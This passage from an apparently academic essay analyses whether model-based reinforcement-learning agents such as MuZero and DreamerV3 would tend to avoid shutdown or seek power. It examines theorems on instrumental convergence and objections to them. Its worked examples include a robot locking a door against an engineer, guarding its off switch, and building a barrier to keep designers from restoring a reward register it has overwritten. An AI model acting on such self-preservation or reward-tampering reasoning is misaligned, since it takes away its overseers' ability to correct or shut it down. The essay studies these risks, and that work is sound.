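For an agent with latent states, the encoder partly determines how many states to count. If it maps every way of counting sheep to one vector, Dreamland counts as one state. If it gives them different vectors, a neural network will still tend to give similar vectors similar scores, so a thousand nearly identical states count for far fewer than a thousand independent draws. Likewise, in the example of the three rooms, if the head always scores the kitchen and the garden alike, the probability is 2/3 even though the encoder separates them.

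This makes the third premise depend on the agent's training. DreamerV3's encoder will probably represent the three rooms as different states, whereas MuZero's may represent them as the same state until the robot finds that one gives more reward than another. Once the encoder distinguishes the rooms, the robot has more to lose by shutting down.

### Choice, chance and incomparable kinds of power

Having more possible outcomes helps an agent only if it can choose between them. Suppose the robot distinguishes the three rooms, but if it stays on, someone else picks its room at random. The robot must then compare the average of the three rooms' rewards with the single reward for being off. If the distribution is symmetric, the average is as likely to be below that reward as above it, so the probability that staying on is better is again 1/2.

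Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, studied agents with randomly selected desires and found that rationality biases them towards options that leave less to chance, options that preserve their present desires, and options that give them more choices later. Gallow found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving oneself. The first and third biases can conflict, because a future with many choices is often less predictable. Gallow had no general answer as to which is stronger in a given decision.

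Tarsney defends a larger part of the thesis. On Tarsney's simplest definition, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other position, and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the position with more power. Survival usually gives an agent more power than death, because a surviving agent could do nothing and mostly get whatever would have happened after its death. This is slightly idealised, since people may treat an idle robot differently from one that is off.

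Many positions can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

| What the agent wants | Expected utility if it can rule one out | Expected utility if it can raise one |
|---|---|---|
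| To avoid one bad outcome (utility 0; the others 1) | 1 | 0.83 |
| To get one good outcome (utility 1; the others 0) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Agents that are easy to please want the first kind of power, while agents that are hard to please want the second. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. To predict that, we need to know something about how the agents get their goals.

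In tasks with rare rewards, a trained reward head outputs about 0 for almost every latent state and about 1 for a few, so the agent gains most from whatever makes those few states more likely. Tarsney adds that the incomparable cases matter less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive under almost any ranking of outcomes.

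### Rewards that depend on history

The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. Because the encoder computes latent states from the history, an agent that adds up predicted rewards is assigning a number to a whole history:

$$U(h_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \rho\big(e(h_t), a_t\big)$$

This reduces to a utility over states of the world only if there is a function $R$ such that

$$\rho\big(e(h_t), a_t\big) = R(w_t) \quad \text{for every history } h_t \text{ that leads to the world state } w_t \text{ and every action } a_t$$

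Real reward signals can break this condition. In DreamerV3's Minecraft task, each item earned a point only once per episode. Two players could stand in the same spot with the same inventory, but only one would get a point for the next log because the other had already earned that point. We could restore the condition by including the record of past items in the state. But if we allow any record into the state, the state can contain the whole history, and the argument becomes trivial.

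To see why, take any behaviour at all, written as a rule $\pi$ that gives an action for every history. Define a reward that is 1 whenever the agent does what the rule prescribes:

$$u(h_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_t)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For any policy $\pi$, we can define a reward over histories that is highest whenever the agent takes the action $\pi$ would take, which makes $\pi$ optimal. Depending on the $\pi$ we choose, the optimal behaviour for a robot could be to guard its off switch or to press it. This generalises Shah's point that even a creature that just twitches maximises some utility function. We therefore can't infer whether an agent will protect itself from the fact that it maximises some utility over histories.

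Considering what most utilities over histories favor, instead of allowing any single one, supports instrumental convergence only under some descriptions of shutdown. Suppose the robot first chooses whether to stay on, and its program then issues two more commands, each "left" or "right". Each complete history gets an independent random utility.

| What counts as a separate history | Histories with the robot on | Histories with it off | Probability that staying on is best |
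|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence of commands, even if the motors are off | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Sequences of commands, which end at shutdown | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| What the camera shows, which is only darkness when off | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |

The last row assumes that each pair of movements gives different images.

The encoder merges many histories into the same latent state, and training fits the reward head to rewards that usually follow recognisable events. The trained head is therefore very unlikely to be an arbitrary function of histories, such as one that rewards a single exact sequence of twitches and nothing else. This gives the argument for instrumental convergence some support, but the support comes from how the agent is trained and how networks generalise, not from the fact that the agent maximises a sum.

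### Trained rewards are not random draws

Every count so far gives equal weight to each assignment of rewards. Thorstad objects that we can learn little from this about any actual agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though most ways of shuffling its values among the states would make it stay on. Similarly, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most shuffles of Thorstad's values favour a crime. That doesn't mean Thorstad nearly became a criminal, because upbringing selects a person's values, just as training selects an agent's.

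Turner and colleagues concede that the shuffled versions of a reward function are not equally likely, because designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to find. Their theorems also assume optimal policies, which trained agents seldom have.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure that uses parameters $\theta$, such as a reward function, to make a choice. Suppose that whenever the parameters lead to a choice from set $A$, there are $n$ ways to permute them that lead to a choice from set $B$ instead, and that no two of these permutations ever produce the same new parameters. Then among the permutations of any $\theta$, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can die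 at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Whenever a utility function makes death best, swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best. These swaps always produce different utility functions, so $n$ is 2.

The procedure doesn't have to be a good optimiser, but it does have to respond to its parameters. A program that always presses the same button isn't retargetable, and neither is one that can't reach the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, an early deep Q-learning agent, never leaves the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards in other rooms can't affect what it learns. They expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. The agent's behaviour also depends on which rewards we swap. If four of five actions kill the player, an agent whose choice depends on rewards for the actions themselves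 will usually die, while one whose choice depends on rewards for later outcomes will usually pick the fifth action.

Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. This fits DreamerV3, because replacing the reward head doesn't change how a finished actor behaves, but training in imagination with the new head would produce a different actor. In MuZero, a new reward head changes the search immediately, but the agent may pursue the new goal badly, because that would require unfamiliar behaviour, for which its model is less accurate.

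Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the other gap, between random rewards and trained ones. They define the training-compatible goals as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. These goals can assign any reward to states the agent hasn't met, so shuffling rewards among those states never conflicts with training. Suppose the agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or go on to other new states, and there are $n$ states that it could reach and then revisit often enough for the discounted number of visits to exceed 1. Then, of the compatible goals that favour either option, at least $n/(n+1)$ favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, that is 3/4 again.

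The discount factor determines which states qualify. If a robot needs $k$ steps to reach a room and then stays there, its discounted number of visits to the room is $\gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. This exceeds 1 for rooms up to 22 steps away with $\gamma = 0.9$, and up to about 1,900 with MuZero's $\gamma = 0.997$.

The set of compatible goals resembles the family of reward heads that gave the same rewards for every real lamp but different rewards for the photograph. A reward head has to match the recorded numbers as well as the behaviour, which rules out more candidates, but neither requirement constrains rewards much in unvisited states. Krakovna and Kramar still assume that training picks a compatible goal at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their result as replacing an idealisation about optimality with one about compatibility with training. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that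 the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it knew in training, but a robot that stays on usually can.

That last point suggests a better reply to Thorstad, which needs no random draw. If the lamp robot can go back to its lamp, we can use the rewards it was trained on. Suppose keeping the lamp lit gives a reward of 1 per step and the head predicts 0 for being off. With $\gamma = 0.997$, staying on is worth up to $1/0.003 \approx 333$ and shutting down is worth 0. The reward its designers chose gives the robot a reason to stay on, even if every shuffled version of that reward would favour shutdown.

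With the same method, we can find cases where shutdown has the higher value. Suppose the designers give a robot a reward of −0.1 per step to make it hurry, and it faces a task it can't finish. Staying on is worth about −33 and shutdown is worth 0, so the robot has a reason to switch itself off. DreamerV3 has a separate network, the continuation head, that predicts whether an episode will continue. If training episodes end at shutdown, this network learns to predict an end there, and rewards after that point count for nothing. Whether shutdown is bad for the agent then depends on the sign of the rewards it would miss. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, which rules out cases like the robot's.

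An agent can also have a reason to avoid shutdown without having a reason to take control. Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown explains how a dangerous agent might persist, not why it would want to disempower anyone. An agent that slightly overvalues green tea has the wrong goals but isn't dangerous. Marklund and colleagues argue that wrong goals do become a concern as agents become more capable. In their model, a designer's true preferences are too complex to learn exactly from any practical amount of data, so the agent has only an imperfect substitute, such as a network fitted to human choices. They prove that, under certain conditions, maximising this substitute leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Their agent chooses its policy with full knowledge of the true environment, which MuZero and Dreamer are far from having. Marklund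 and colleagues also say that limits on capability can keep the outcome safe and even make it valuable.

### A goal in the world

If the lamp robot values the lamp being lit, it ranks states of the world, and the first two premises hold about as well as they ever do for a learned agent. How strongly it favours survival depends on the exact goal. If the lamp needs repair every day and nobody else will do it, the robot must keep running. If a second robot can take over, the first loses almost nothing by being off. If the goal is to have lit the lamp once, survival no longer helps the robot after the first success.

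The fourth premise is less secure. It requires the robot's model to predict that the lamps will go dark if someone comes to turn the robot off. A robot that nobody switched off during training has no examples of this. DreamerV3's model may well represent an engineer walking towards the switch, because the engineer is conspicuous, and still predict that the lamps will stay lit. MuZero's model need not represent the engineer at all.

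Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's goals intact, and Gallow's results support this for agents that foresee how their desires might change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue instead that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The dispute does not apply to MuZero, because its search does not account for later training. A MuZero-like robot could guard its off switch and still let its designers change what it values.

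### A goal of high reward

If the robot values the number in its register, it has all the lamp robot's reasons to stay on, since a robot that is off receives nothing. If it gains control of that number, it also has that control to protect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent that has gained control of its reward has an incentive to preserve itself and to acquire power and resources, in order to keep the rewards coming. The paper relies on the argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne about agents that intervene in their own reward.

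We can estimate how much the robot would pay for this protection. Suppose it has overwritten the register and gets 10 at every step, but at each step there is a 0.1% chance that someone will restore the register for good, after which the robot gets nothing. It could spend $k$ steps building a barrier, during which it earns nothing and nobody interferes, and then be safe forever. The two plans are worth

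$$\text{carry on: } \frac{10}{1-0.999\,\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{build first: } \gamma^k\,\frac{10}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.997$, the barrier is worth building if it takes at most 95 steps, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ it isn't worth even one step. A far-sighted robot that values the lamp may also have reason to build a barrier, but only against people who would darken the lamp. The robot that values its register has to keep out everyone who might correct it, including the designers, who have good reason to do so.

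This motive requires the model to represent the register and the people who might restore it, and as we saw, MuZero's training on Atari games gives it no reason to represent either. The motive also concerns the reward that arrives, not the output of the reward head. If the robot valued a high output from whatever head it had, it could rewrite the head. It would then care about surviving only if the new head gave being off a lower score than being on, and a head that outputs 100 for everything does not.

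### Errors in the model

A robot that pursues the overrated corner still ranks outcomes, but it ranks them by latent states that may not correspond to any stable part of the world. In the simplest case, this doesn't weaken its reason to avoid shutdown. If the reward head predicts a reward of 3 per step in the corner and 0 when the robot is off, the robot has as much reason to stay on as it would if the corner really were valuable.

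But the error may be in the reward predicted for shutdown itself. A robot that has never been off has no recorded rewards for that state, so its reward head's prediction there is a guess. If the guess is 3 per step and the lamp gives 1, the robot will go and switch itself off. If the errors are wholly arbitrary, the probability that the robot avoids shutdown depends on how many latent states the model has for being on and for being off, as in the earlier table of merged and separate states.

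Errors in the model also make an agent less likely to achieve what it pursues. In the Doom experiment, survival was the goal itself rather than a means to another goal, yet an agent trained in a nearly deterministic model learned to survive only in that model. An agent that sought resources as a means to another goal could likewise pursue resources that exist only in its model.

Some errors in predicted reward are short-lived, which weakens the case for acquiring resources more than the case for self-preservation. An agent may be able to avoid an off switch with one action, but stockpiling parts for next month makes sense only if the agent will still have the same goal then. A preference that depends on a quirk of one latent state may vanish at the next training update, or when someone moves a box and the latent state changes. If the agent's weights are fixed, its errors persist for as long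 as the same latent states recur.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The theorems assume an agent that works out all the consequences of its choice. With a shorter horizon, the result of the count can reverse. Go back to the hallway, with rewards between 0 and 1, and suppose that reaching any of the three rooms takes $k$ steps longer than shutting down and earns nothing on the way. With uniformly distributed rewards, staying on is best with probability

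$$\tfrac{3}{4}\,\gamma^k$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this falls below 1/2 when the rooms are 4 steps further away than the switch. With $\gamma = 0.997$, they must be 135 steps further away. For a robot that acts ten times a second, $\gamma = 0.997$ gives a horizon of about 33 seconds, which is plenty of time to dodge a hand but very little to amass resources. Bengio and colleagues list short planning horizons among the ways to make agents safer.

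The discount factor is only an upper limit on how far ahead an agent looks. MuZero's five-step unrolls and DreamerV3's 15-step rollouts are far shorter than that limit. MuZero can still consider what happens after its five steps, because the value estimate that follows them has a weight of $0.997^5$, or 98.5%.

Suppose an engineer will switch the lamp robot off in 200 steps unless it locks the door now, which means giving up one step's reward of 1. The reward it would save has a discounted value of $0.997^{200} \times 333 \approx 183$, so locking the door is the better choice. A search of 50 simulations can't look far enough ahead to reach the shutdown, so the robot will lock the door only if its value estimate is already lower when an engineer is on the way and the door is open. It can learn this if it has been through many such days. Each shutdown lowers the value estimate for the moments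 just before it, and MuZero's training targets carry that information back about ten steps at a time, until the estimate is lower for an open door in the morning. The robot can then choose to lock the door without a plan that includes the shutdown. If this is the first engineer it has met, neither the search nor the value estimate gives it a reason to lock the door.

So value estimates extend an agent's horizon mainly along paths that resemble its experience. For a new threat or an untried way of gaining resources, the horizon is closer to the depth of the search or rollout. The safe horizon discussed earlier limits it further, since a model that is slightly wrong at every step may rank long plans in the wrong order. MuZero and Dreamer can therefore learn to protect themselves against familiar dangers, but the surprising strategies that worry people, such as disabling a switch that nobody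 has used, would need longer and more accurate planning in unfamiliar situations.

The agents' results in games are weak evidence about whether they have begun to do this. DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 collect wood, stone and iron in Minecraft, but their designers had already set these items as goals, so the agents may not be gathering them for a further end. A better test would reward only obtaining a diamond, let the agent learn from ordinary play what tools and shutdown do, and then offer it a tool it had never needed or a switch it had never seen anyone use. *The Veto Variable* also treats whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable as an open empirical question.
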